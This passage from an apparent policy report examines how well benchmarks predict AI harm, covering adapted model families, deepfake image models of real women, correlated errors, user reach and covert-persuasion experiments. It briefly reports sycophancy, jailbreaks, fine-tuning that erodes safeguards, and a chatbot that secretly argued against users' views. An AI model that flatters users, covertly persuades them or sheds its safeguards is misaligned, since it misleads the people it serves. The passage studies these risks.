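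The figures for children don't prove that benchmarks fail to predict harm. The researchers didn't record which company's model was involved or compare the incidents with any model's scores, so their data can't show whether more capable models caused fewer incidents. Some of the systems, such as the weapons detector, weren't foundation models. The two coders' agreement on each incident's main failure was 0.67, on a scale where researchers usually want at least 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions. Choosing a single failure for each incident may also understate the model's part in it.

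Public reports are also more likely to cover sudden, shocking harm than slow harm such as dependence on a chatbot. But the results strongly suggest that regulators would miss many harms to children if they looked only at the model. Even if a third of the deployment failures were really model failures, deployment would still be the largest category.

### Capability, propensity and a double trigger

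Ordinary benchmarks measure a model's capability, which is what it can do, rather than its propensity, which is what it tends to do. One model may be able to write a convincing phishing email but refuse to, while another may delete files that nobody asked it to touch.

Ren and colleagues found that more capable models often didn't behave better. They did much better on ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral considerations. But they were more likely to repeat whatever answer the user preferred, a tendency that had a correlation of 0.67 with capability. They were also slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

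Vanschoren (2025), one of the researchers behind the proposed EU score, suggests adding tests of propensity. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* proposes a "dual-trigger" system, in which regulators would consider both a model's capability score and its safety benchmark results. This could catch a model that is not among the most capable but is unusually likely to help with cyberattacks.

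Testing would again take place in stages. Every model would undergo the cheap capability tests and some quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that exceeded a capability threshold, or that developers intended for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would undergo detailed safety tests. The quick tests would not cover hacking or weapons, so a model with average general ability but unusual knowledge of dangerous viruses could miss the detailed tests that would reveal the problem.

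It is also unclear whether a model would have to set off both triggers or just one. If the law required both, the developer of a very capable model might escape extra duties by training it to refuse the kinds of request used in the tests. If either were enough, the law might cover far too many models. Vanschoren notes that many models give unsafe answers more than 10% of the time on AILuminate, a safety benchmark covering 12 kinds of hazard. A strict pass mark would therefore catch many models that pose no large-scale risk.

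The bigger difficulty is that many of the available safety benchmarks measure capability. Vanschoren reviews the tests for four kinds of systemic risk:

| Risk | State of the tests | Example | What the example measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Fairly mature | CyberSecEval, which includes hacking tasks and tests of misuse | Capability and propensity |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Under development | RAND's tests of biological knowledge | Capability |
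| Harmful manipulation | Early | MakeMePay, in which one AI tries to talk another into sending it money | Mostly capability |
| Loss of control | Early | METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time | Capability |

These tests are useful, but several would not provide the separate check that the double trigger needs. Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they examined closely tracked general capability. One was TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions that Vanschoren lists among the tests relevant to manipulation. Its correlation with general capability was 0.81. A regulator who used it as the second trigger would largely be measuring capability again, and the most capable models would tend to look the safest.

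The choice of formula can make the same difference. Ren and colleagues compared two ways to measure calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, because it also improves when a model gets more answers right. A measure based only on the gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.20. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, which would be a sensible requirement for any benchmark used as a legal trigger.

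Existing safety benchmarks are not good enough to be the only basis for deciding which models face extra duties. Vanschoren accepts that they are immature, cover few of the relevant harms and need support from red-teaming, in which experts actively try to make a model misbehave. They would work better as a warning. If a model carries out a realistic attack in a test, the regulator has good reason to investigate. If it doesn't, it may still be capable of the attack, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way. Cybersecurity is probably the best place to start, because its tests are more developed and it is relatively easy to check whether an attack worked.

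### Which harms scores predict

Benchmark scores are most useful for predicting harms that require a highly capable model, such as complex cyberattacks. They help estimate *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, in the formula for expected harm. For these harms, a low score may be more informative than a high one. If a model can't complete simple hacking tasks in a well-run test with suitable tools, it is unlikely to carry out a long attack alone. A high score shows that an attack may be possible, but not whether anyone will try one or whether the target's defences will stop it.

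Scores are less useful for predicting everyday mistakes. If a test closely resembles the model's actual work, its scores can give a reasonable estimate of how often the model will be wrong. But they don't measure how many people will rely on the model's answers, or how many products would stop working because of a shared fault.

Benchmark scores are worst at predicting harms that build up over months or that fall on people who never used the model. They are somewhat better at predicting harmful behaviour by the model itself, because evaluators can test for it, but a model's general capability is a poor guide to the results of those tests.

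For some harms, capability matters only up to a point. An app can't produce a convincing fake nude until its image model is good enough. Once many models are good enough, small differences in their benchmark scores reveal little about which ones people will use for abuse. That depends much more on how easy each model is to get and modify, and on which safeguards remain after people modify it.

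## Adapted versions and the harm done with them

To learn whether widely adapted models do more harm, researchers have to find the adapted versions and work out what people use them for. Finding them is the easier part, at least for open models, because many people upload their versions to public sites and record which model they started from.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of all 1.86 million models then public on Hugging Face. An uploader can tag a model with its parent's name and its relation to that parent: a fine-tuned version, an adapter (an add-on such as a LoRA), a compressed copy, or a merge, which combines the weights of two or more models. The researchers could assemble whole family trees by following these tags from child to parent.

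IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of the 18 made directly from it, 13 were compressed copies and five were fine-tuned versions. The rest all descend from two of those five. Other family trees are much deeper, with a few models nearly 40 generations from the original.

Adapted versions mostly differ from their parent models in the same ways. They tend to support fewer languages, and the ones that remain are usually English. Their documentation is about half as long, and around 30% of them have descriptions that include a phrase such as "automatically generated". In 15% of some 320,000 pairs of parent and adapted models, the adapted model has a different licence. The usual change is from a company's own licence, such as Google's for its Gemma models, to a standard one that allows almost any use. Google's licence forbids sexually explicit uses and requires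 adapters to pass its terms on, so some of these changes probably break it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that developers have been adding restrictions to their licences. Many adapters drop these restrictions.

Laufer and colleagues also compared the tags of related models and found that models adapted from the same parent were more like each other than like the parent. If adapters made changes at random, the opposite would usually be true. Some of the resemblance may come from tags that training software fills in automatically. But the resemblance also suggests that many adapters do much the same thing to a model, in which case a hundred versions represent far fewer than a hundred uses.

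In these trees, a download of a fine-tuned Llama could be credited either to Meta or to the person who fine-tuned it. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which covers 2.2 billion downloads, credits the original developer in some of its analyses. Even on that basis, the combined share of Google, Meta and OpenAI fell from between 40% and 60% before late 2022 to a marginal share by 2025. Among models released in the year to August 2025, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team had 14% of downloads, while three groups that mainly repackage other people's models to run more efficiently had more than 22%. A regulator who wanted to warn users about a flaw in a model might therefore need help from organisations that did not train it.

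### An index of breadth

Once researchers have sorted a model's adapted versions by use, they can measure how varied the uses are. The index that Hötte and colleagues applied to patents works here too. Breadth is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares, where each share is now the proportion of versions that serve one use. Suppose two models have 1,000 adapted versions each:

| | Model A | Model B |
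|---|---|---|
| Versions for role-play chat | 910 | 100 |
| Versions for each of nine other uses | 10 | 100 |
| Sum of squared shares | 0.829 | 0.100 |
| Breadth | 0.171 | 0.900 |
| Effective number of uses | 1.2 | 10 |

For model A, the sum is 0.91² + 9 × 0.01², or 0.829. For model B, it is 10 × 0.1², or 0.1. The last row shows 1 divided by the sum, which is easier to interpret. Model A has ten uses, but its versions are about as concentrated as if it had 1.2 equally common uses.

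The index doesn't measure the number of versions, so a model with ten versions, one for each use, would get the same 0.9 as model B. It also depends on how finely someone divides the uses. If an official filed all ten uses under "text generation", both models would have a breadth of zero.

Hugging Face's own task labels are about as coarse. A tool that writes discharge letters and one that writes phishing emails both count as text generation. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) used the same collection of models and found that fine-tuning usually leaves the label unchanged. Of 22,928 fine-tuned versions of text-generation models, only 50 had a label for working with images and text together. Laufer and colleagues found that the label changed in 23% of the pairs they examined, but some of those changes are between near-synonyms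 such as "image-to-text" and "image-text-to-text". Measuring breadth properly requires reading the models' descriptions, which are getting shorter.

### What the counts miss

The most obvious gap in this measure is closed models. Mythos Preview has no adapted versions on Hugging Face, so its measured breadth is undefined, however many tasks its customers use it for. The measure also misses versions of open models that companies fine-tune for their own use and keep private.

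Even public family trees of models are incomplete, because they depend on uploaders naming the parent. About 60% of the models for images and text in Cebrian's data had no recorded parent. Some were new, but others may have been adapted from an unnamed model. Laufer and colleagues also treat different sizes of the same model, such as the versions of Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion weights, as the starting points of separate families.

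Compressed copies have the opposite effect, since they add to the count without adding a use. Merges are harder to classify. A merge of a medical model and a legal model might do something new or only do both jobs a little worse, and it belongs to two families at once. Nearly half of the links Cebrian recorded from text-generation models were merges (11,594) or compressed copies (10,487).

Many uploads also go almost unused. *Economies of Open Intelligence* left out more than a million models with fewer than 200 downloads and still covered 97.6% of all downloads. Weighting versions by downloads would partly correct for this, although downloads are a poor guide to how many people use a model.

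### Deepfake versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux

The most detailed study of harmful adapted versions is about images. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched Hugging Face and Civitai, a site where people share image models, for models adapted to generate pictures of identifiable individuals. Their data end in December 2024.

The researchers began with Civitai, where uploaders can tag a model "Celebrity". An initial check showed that almost all models with this tag were meant to produce realistic images of a real person, and were usually named after that person. They found 34,439 such models, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Four in five were LoRAs, which can be made with only a small set of photographs and a good home computer.

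Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women, one a man and two mixed groups. Most of the women were actors or musicians, but many subjects could hardly be called celebrities. More than 1,000 of the 34,439 models had tags linking their subject to Instagram, and one of those subjects had fewer than 10,000 followers there. About 15% of the models were tagged "sexy". Only 77 were tagged "nude", probably because Civitai banned sexual images of real people and an explicit tag would have attracted attention.

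The models came from 2,804 users. Half of the users had uploaded only one, but a single user had uploaded 975. The researchers conclude that banning a few prolific uploaders could help.

In the second part of the study, the researchers examined which original models people were adapting. They covered two open-weight families: Stable Diffusion, which dates from 2022, and Flux, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. They searched both sites for versions with either name in the title, then removed compressed copies and rarely downloaded models. On Civitai they kept only LoRAs. That left 15,349 versions, which they labelled by hand from their names and descriptions. They counted a version as a deepfake model if it targeted an identifiable person, even if the uploader named only a character that person had played.

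| | Hugging Face | Civitai | Both sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion versions | 3,872 | 7,119 | 10,991 |
| of which deepfake models | 11 (0.3%) | 799 (11%) | 810 (7%) |
| Flux versions | 1,286 | 3,072 | 4,358 |
| of which deepfake models | 186 (14%) | 1,085 (35%) | 1,271 (29%) |

About 96% of the deepfake models targeted women. Civitai gave only lifetime downloads for its deepfake models, about 1.5 million in total, and Hugging Face gave only monthly downloads, about 78,000, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

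People on both sites were adapting the same two model families, but a version of Stable Diffusion was about 40 times as likely to be a deepfake model on Civitai as on Hugging Face, and a version of Flux was more than twice as likely. Part of the gap arises because the Civitai sample contained only LoRAs, the format that most makers of deepfake models prefer. The sites' rules also differed. Hugging Face banned content published without the consent of the people it represents. Civitai restricted the images that people could show on the site but did not clearly ban models of real people, so an uploader could comply by choosing modest sample pictures. Hugging Face seems to have enforced its stricter rule mainly when someone complained, since nearly 200 deepfake models were still there.

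*Deepfakes on Demand* measures the supply of tools, not the harm people did with them. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images, so they could not check what the models produced. A download is also not proof that anyone made or shared a sexual image. But one download can lead to thousands of images, and the count leaves out models that people made at home or shared privately, so the true number of deepfake models is certainly higher than the number found.

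### Why a score for the original model would have missed this

Image benchmarks typically measure how realistic a model's pictures are and how well they match the request. Evaluators who tested Flux this way in August 2024 would have learned that it was very good. That would have been relevant, because Hawkins and colleagues think its quality helped to make deepfake models more common. But the tests would not have shown whether people could use Flux to make deepfakes of a particular woman with 10,000 Instagram followers. The original model had probably never learned her face, and someone later added the ability to depict her using a few of her photographs.

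A safety test of the original model would have done little better. Evaluators could have asked for nude pictures of famous people and recorded how often the model refused, but that refusal rate would not apply to a version that somebody had trained to make such pictures and was running at home without filters.

A test of how easily Flux could be repurposed might have revealed the risk. An evaluator could have adapted the model to generate images of a consenting volunteer and recorded how little time, money and skill it took. The result would have shown that strangers could do the same to anyone whose photographs were online.

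Openness explains the pattern better than benchmark scores do. Closed models such as Midjourney also make realistic pictures, but Hawkins and colleagues note that non-consensual images are often harder to make with them, because their developers filter the output.

Breadth of adaptation explains much less. Stable Diffusion had two and a half times as many versions in the sample as Flux, but Flux had more deepfake models despite having been out for only five months. A regulator who ranked the two families by number of adapted versions would have put them in the wrong order.

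The properties of the original models also cannot explain the gap between the two sites, because both had the same model families. Any real part of the gap must come from the sites' rules, enforcement and users.

### Flaws that pass to adapted versions

Deepfake models do harm because somebody adapted them for that purpose. Adapted versions can also do unintended harm by inheriting a fault from the original model.

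Security flaws are the easiest kind to trace. Some model files use a format that can run hidden commands on the computer that opens them. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) started from 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged for this or similar problems. People had fine-tuned 136 of these into 419 new models, 43 of which were also flagged.

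That is about one in ten, which is probably an undercount. One flagged model, a sentiment classifier, had 24 children, and only four of them had switched to a safer file format. Most of the 24 had never been scanned, so the database could not have flagged them. Even so, inheritance accounts for few of the flaws in the database. Of 3,765 flagged models with a recorded parent, only 57 had a parent that was also flagged.

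Habits of the original model can survive adaptation too. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) studied why language models give such similar answers to open-ended requests. When asked for a metaphor about time, for example, a model will very often choose a river. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on about 1,000 examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. The model still chose a river 48% of the time and did not pick up the sandwich metaphor. When the added example instead matched the model's most common answer for a topic, that answer's share rose to between 48% and 92%. They conclude that fine-tuning amplifies habits from the original training much more easily than it introduces new ones.

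A tendency to favor rivers is harmless, but a model might similarly associate nurses with women or chest pain with anxiety. Someone adapting the model without knowing about such an association is unlikely to remove it by accident, but it can be removed on purpose. The model did learn the sandwich example when the researchers included five to seven copies of it.

Further training can weaken the safeguards that a developer built into a model, even when whoever adapts it only wants to make it better at an ordinary job. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes this as a supply-chain risk, because an organisation may download a fine-tuned model from a public site without repeating the safety work that went into the original. The developer's tests of the original therefore become weaker evidence of safety with each generation of adaptation, and thinner documentation makes it harder to tell what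 has changed.

### Algorithmic monoculture and shared errors

If many organisations build on one model, they may all make the same mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan call such reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture". They found that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse even when that algorithm is more accurate.

Suppose two firms each hire one person from a pool with a single outstanding applicant. A screening program identifies that applicant 80% of the time, and each firm's own recruiters do so 60% of the time. The program and the two teams of recruiters make mistakes independently, and a coin toss decides which firm chooses first. If both firms rely on their recruiters, the applicant gets a job unless both teams make a mistake, so the chance is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. If both use the program, the chance is 80%, because the program makes the same mistake for both firms.

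Neither firm has a reason to go back to its recruiters, however. These are a firm's chances of hiring the outstanding applicant:

| | The other firm uses the program | The other firm uses recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses the program | 40% | 56% |
| This firm uses recruiters | 36% | 42% |

Each firm is better off with the program whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and each ends up with a 40% chance instead of the 42% it could have had.

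The applicant may lose more than the firms do. Bommasani and four co-authors were concerned about people whom every system fails, and measured the problem with a ratio:

homogenisation = share of people whom every system fails ÷ share expected if the systems failed independently

If three employers' systems each wrongly reject 20% of applicants and their errors are independent, all three will wrongly reject 0.2³, or 0.8%, of applicants. If all three actually wrongly reject the same 4%, the ratio of the actual rate to the rate expected by chance is 5. For systems built on one foundation model, this ratio depended on how the model was adapted. Freezing the model and training only a small final layer consistently produced more uniform failures than fine-tuning did. Counting the adapted versions would not reveal this difference.

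People who use different models may still get the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had guessed at random. In a second set of 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Pairs from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often, by about seven or eight percentage points in the larger set. But most of the agreement remained between models with neither in common, and agreement was strongest among the most accurate models.

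*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar results more recently. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. If one model's answer was wrong, a law firm that checked it against several others would often find the same mistake.

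Random guessing may be the wrong comparison, because some wrong answers are tempting even to people. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes this objection more generally, arguing that any claim of "too much" agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and found more shared failure than they expected by chance, even after correcting for tempting wrong answers. They made this correction by using other models to estimate how often wrong answers to each question coincide. It doesn't seem to account fully for questions that are hard for every model, so some of the excess may come from the difficulty of the questions rather than similarity between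 the models.

They also found a way to tell which pairs of models were most likely to fail together. They measured how much space a file-compression program saved by compressing two models' answers to unrelated open-ended questions together, which indicates how many patterns the answers share. Shared failure was 0.17 for the most similar pairs and 0.09 for the least similar, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. An organisation that wants a second model as a check could use this test to choose one, since products from different companies may still fail together.

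It is less clear how much harm shared errors do. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank real CVs and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. However, all the firms were filling the same job, so careful human recruiters would also have turned down many of the same people.

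*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared algorithm makes it more likely that some people will be shut out everywhere. Kim and colleagues also cite theoretical work in which monoculture helps applicants on average, because firms still fill about the same number of jobs and the applicants they favour can choose between several offers. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) found that AI agents in a simulated freight market made extremely similar choices on the first day. How long this lasted depended on the market's institutions, not on which models the agents used.

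The main lesson for regulators is that the size of one model's family is a poor measure of monoculture. It can overstate the risk because fine-tuned versions may no longer share the same errors, and understate it because models from rival families make the same errors.

### What breadth adds to openness and popularity

Openness explains more than any other factor about where harmful adapted versions come from, but Hugging Face alone hosts about two million open models, so a regulator needs another way to choose which ones to watch. Popularity helps narrow the list. Stable Diffusion and Flux were among the most downloaded image models in the world, so a regulator who looked only at the most popular open models would have found both. Popularity would not have ranked them correctly, however, since one version of Stable Diffusion had about three times as many monthly downloads as the leading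 version of Flux.

Adding the breadth index to these two measures could make the ranking worse. Suppose an image model has 100 adapted versions for each of ten uses, one of which is deepfakes. Its breadth is 0.90. If the number of deepfake versions then rises to 1,000 and nothing else changes, its breadth falls to 0.70. The model would look less general and less in need of oversight, even though abuse had increased.

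Breadth is more useful for dealing with accidents. If someone discovers a dangerous fault in a popular open model, the regulator needs to know whether its adapted versions are nearly all role-play chatbots or are also used in hospitals, banks and courts. The regulator could not work out which sectors to warn from the model's openness or download counts. A list of the uses would help more with this than the index calculated from it.

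The same list could also reveal abuse. Calculating breadth requires sorting a model's versions by use, as Hawkins and colleagues did by hand for more than 15,000 versions. They found that deepfake models made up a growing share of new Flux LoRAs on Civitai, reaching 44% in December 2024. Anyone sorting the uploads each month would have seen the problem within four months of Flux's release.

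## Harm that grows with the number of users

A popular chatbot can do harm that nobody intends, simply because so many people rely on it, whereas people who make deepfake models know what they are doing. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) examine this unintended harm in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another outside study for the Joint Research Centre. They argue that the EU could reasonably consider a model's reach, as well as its capabilities, when deciding whether it poses systemic risk.

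Their definition of reach covers only direct interaction, in which someone gives the model an input and it responds. It includes people who type a question into a chatbot or upload a contract for analysis, but not people who read an AI-written article or whose email passes through an AI spam filter. Almost every internet user comes across the output of the major models, so counting indirect exposure would give all of those models much the same enormous reach.

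### Small biases across millions of users

Chatbots influence which information people see and how it is presented. The effect on any one person may be slight and gradual, but Röttger and colleagues argue that millions of slight effects can add up to a large one on society. They are mainly concerned about bias, and give four examples:

- a model that argues against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it
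- a model that falls back on gender stereotypes when it writes stories
- a model that assumes American customs, which could make cultures more alike and serve other users less well
- a model that gives misleading answers about climate change

Even a model that isn't very capable can cause these harms through ordinary use, so tests for dangerous capabilities won't detect them.

Röttger and colleagues expect harm that grows with the number of users to be less severe than the harm the most capable models might cause, because "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes". But they think it is much more certain, since experts disagree about how likely an AI-assisted biological attack is, while harm from reach is, in their view, "almost certainly materialising right now". They infer this from how widely people already use these models and cite no measurements of the harm.

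Classifying a popular model as a systemic risk would help only if the resulting duties addressed bias. Röttger and colleagues checked the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. The draft's four main risks all came from advanced capabilities, and it listed discrimination and threats to democracy only as further risks to consider. Some of its measures, such as protecting a model's weights, would do little to reduce a chatbot's bias. Others, such as written risk assessments, could cover bias as easily as hacking. The study leaves open whether the benefit would justify regulating more companies and perhaps giving less attention to the most dangerous capabilities.

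### How to count a model's users

Under the proposal, organisations that host a model for other people would report its users to the authorities every month. A user would be anyone who made more than a set number of requests that month. The number should be above one, to leave out people who try a chatbot once, but low enough to include casual users.

Hosts would count users of apps and websites separately from customers who connect their own software to the model through an API (application programming interface). For a website that doesn't require registration, the host would count internet addresses, which is less accurate because one person may use several. For an API, it would count customers rather than requests, since one customer may make millions.

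The API count has an obvious weakness, which is that one customer may be a company whose app has a million users. The solution is for the company that runs the app to report as well. Suppose a model is available in three places:

| Host | What it counts | Users reported |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own chatbot | Registered users | 900,000 |
| A cloud company | API customers | 4,000 |
| A homework app, one of those 4,000 customers | Registered users | 600,000 |
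| Total | | 1,504,000 |

Without the homework app's report, the total would be 904,000, and the model would fall below a threshold of one million. But adding the reports counts some people twice. If 550,000 pupils use both the app and the chatbot, the model has only about 954,000 users and shouldn't have crossed the threshold. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have a negligible effect overall, but they have no data on this, and the overlap could be large for a model built into many apps.

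If hosts rather than developers report user numbers, the count can include open models. Meta can't know how many people use a copy of Llama on someone else's servers, but whoever runs the servers can. Röttger and colleagues suggest exempting small hosts by setting the reporting threshold in the thousands of users, which they expect would leave hundreds of organisations to report. The threshold for counting a model's reach towards systemic risk would be much higher, probably in the millions. (The AI Act already presumes a high impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU.) Nobody knows how many people use each model, so Röttger and colleagues suggest collecting reports for several months before setting either threshold. They don't address whether the Act allows the authorities to demand these reports.

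Another difficulty is deciding what counts as one model. The proposal would count each dated version of GPT-4o separately. If a developer spread 12 million users evenly over six versions with the same bias, each version would have two million users and fall below a threshold of three million. Fine-tuned versions of an open model could divide its users in the same way. Regulators would need a rule for combining the user counts of closely related versions.

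Röttger and colleagues reject all public figures, including downloads, online mentions and search traffic, even though these would be easier to collect. These figures don't show how many people used a particular model in a particular month, or how many of those people were in the EU. Closed models can't be downloaded, and companies could easily inflate online mentions. Survey respondents may know that they use ChatGPT, but they rarely know which version of which model answered them. Even if they did, the authorities would have to survey a large sample in every member state about once a month.

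### Critical settings and indirect exposure

The proposed count treats all users alike, because Röttger and colleagues assume that the authorities can't see what people ask. Someone looking for recipes and an engineer controlling a power grid would each count as one user. The researchers acknowledge that a model may pose systemic risk when people use it in infrastructure, healthcare or finance, but consider this outside the study's scope.

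Reach leaves out some of the most serious cases. If 300 doctors use a model to decide which of 200,000 patients need an urgent scan, its reach is 300, because the patients never interact with it. Li and colleagues found that most of the incidents they studied harmed someone other than the user, so reach may omit most of the people at risk. It also omits anyone who runs a model at home for personal use. They are probably too few to affect a count in the millions, but they include many of the people who make deepfakes.

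Reach is therefore a reasonable measure of how many people a chatbot could influence through conversation. Whether the combined influence is large is an empirical question.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The best test so far comes from politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, but then had one conversation in which it openly tried to change their minds.

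| | Covert, over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change on a yes-or-no policy question | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The estimated covert effect is so small that it may be due to chance. A simple comparison of two groups, if all groups were equal in size, would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations, more than twice the estimated effect. Adjusting for people's initial views would make the estimate more precise, but the true effect could still be zero or a few percentage points. Detecting a one-point change reliably with a simple comparison would take about 39,000 people per group, which helps explain why there is little direct evidence on small biases.

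The open conversation's effect fits with earlier research. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. Its advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster, since coached experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length. A chatbot that has to wait for a topic to come up, and then hide its purpose, has far less opportunity to supply that information.

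In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction: people must receive a message before they can accept it and be persuaded. Most experiments ensure that people receive the message by assigning them to a political conversation, but in everyday life many users never raise politics. For this reason, Velez and colleagues conclude that such experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy.

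Their argument is strong, but some people ask chatbots for political advice. If one user in 20 had an open conversation as persuasive as the one in the experiment, the average shift across all users would be about one point (21 ÷ 20). That would match the effect of covertly persuading every user for eight weeks. Part of the effect would wear off, though. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of one conversation remained a month later.

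The covert chatbot was also meant to persuade people, whereas Röttger and colleagues are mostly worried about bias that nobody intended. Unintended bias would probably have less effect. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models told to argue for a side changed people's opinions, but the same models had no detectable effect when they only provided information. This null result was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

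Other experiments are less reassuring. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes one with 1,912 people that examined, among other things, the slant a model picks up from its training data. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* reports that a few conversations with a biased chatbot could shift political opinions. That study measured opinions only right after the conversations, so it can't show how long the shift lasted.

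Tadepalli (2026) asks in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* why such persuasive systems have left no evidence of persuasion outside experiments. There may have been very little persuasion. Opinion polls may also have missed it, since an ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points and couldn't detect a one-point change.

### What one percentage point means for a population

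Even a one-point shift among ten million people could mean 100,000 changed minds. For comparison, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* cites research in which campaign advertisements changed people's choice of candidate by 0.7 points, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

Multiplying by the number of users overstates the political effect, however, because the chatbot in the experiment argued against whatever each person already believed. If it talked to equal numbers of supporters and opponents of a policy, the changes of mind on each side would largely cancel out. A biased model would push everyone in the same direction, so only people who started on the other side could switch to its position.

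Suppose 40 million people vote in a referendum. Ten million of them use a biased model, and half of those users start out opposed to the position it favors. If 1% of these five million people switch sides because of the model, 50,000 votes change. Each switch moves the margin by two votes, so the margin changes by 100,000 votes, or 0.25% of the total. Few referendums are close enough for that to change the result.

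The experiment can't show what would happen over several years. If opinion kept moving by one point every eight weeks, it would shift by 6.5 points in a year, and the margin in the referendum would change by 1.6% of the vote. But people might stop noticing the chatbot's arguments, or hear the opposite view from friends. Rival chatbots could cancel out one another's biases, but they could also reinforce them, since models from different companies often make the same errors. If they did reinforce them, the combined effect could be large even if no single model had enough users to cross a threshold.

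The experiment also doesn't cover stereotypes, cultural differences or false information, three of the four examples that Röttger and colleagues give. People often have firm views about economic policy but may have none on whether two medicines are safe to take together, so a chatbot's answer about the medicines could matter much more.

The same may be true of shopping, where people ask for a recommendation and can act on it immediately. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied this in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, with 2,012 people who chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The political experiment is a poor guide to how much a biased answer would matter here, because these customers have already asked for the message.

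The experiment also tested only a chatbot that disagreed with its users. A more common fault in models is telling people what they want to hear. Such agreement might change few votes but make people more confident in views they already hold, and a yes-or-no question would not detect the added confidence.

The evidence so far suggests that small political biases do little harm over a couple of months. It doesn't justify concluding that the same is true of every kind of bias, or that the wide use of AI is almost certainly causing serious harm.

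### Recorded incidents and growing use

Harm from reach also includes mistakes that people notice and report, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice. Williams and Scurrell cite annual counts from Stanford University's AI Index:

| Year | Recorded AI incidents | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 149 | – |
| 2024 | 233 | 56% |
| 2025 | 362 | 55% |

The 2025 figure is a record, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). Williams and Scurrell consider the counts severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet about incidents and laws often require them to report only the most serious cases. Incident collections also cover more than foundation models. The AI Incident Database, for instance, includes the case of a former California police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing.

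Recorded incidents more than doubled in two years, but AI use grew much faster. In the comparison by Trout and colleagues described earlier, usage rose about 19-fold and incidents almost fourfold. They built each index by dividing every data series by its 2023 value, where they had one, and averaging the results. The usage index combines the numbers of ChatGPT and Gemini users, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text that models process, and companies' spending on API access, which counts double.

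Incidents per unit of use in 2025 were 20% of their 2023 level, and leaving out any single data series gives a figure between 11% and 31%. But the size of the fall depends heavily on which measures one compares. Business spending on API access rose 25-fold, while media-reported incidents only about doubled. In the only comparison where both figures come from one company, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports rose 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while daily messages to ChatGPT rose 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%.

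Reporting habits could explain some or all of the decline. Multiplying the three factors that Mengesha and colleagues identified gives the number on record:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harmful incidents per use × share of incidents reported

The first term rose 19.3-fold and the total rose 3.8-fold. What happened to the actual harm depends on how the share reported changed:

| Share of incidents reported | Harmful incidents per use, compared with 2023 | Total harmful incidents, compared with 2023 |
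|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 10% | 1.9 times |
| Unchanged | 20% | 3.8 times |
| Halved | 39% | 7.5 times |
| Fell by 80% | 98% | 18.9 times |

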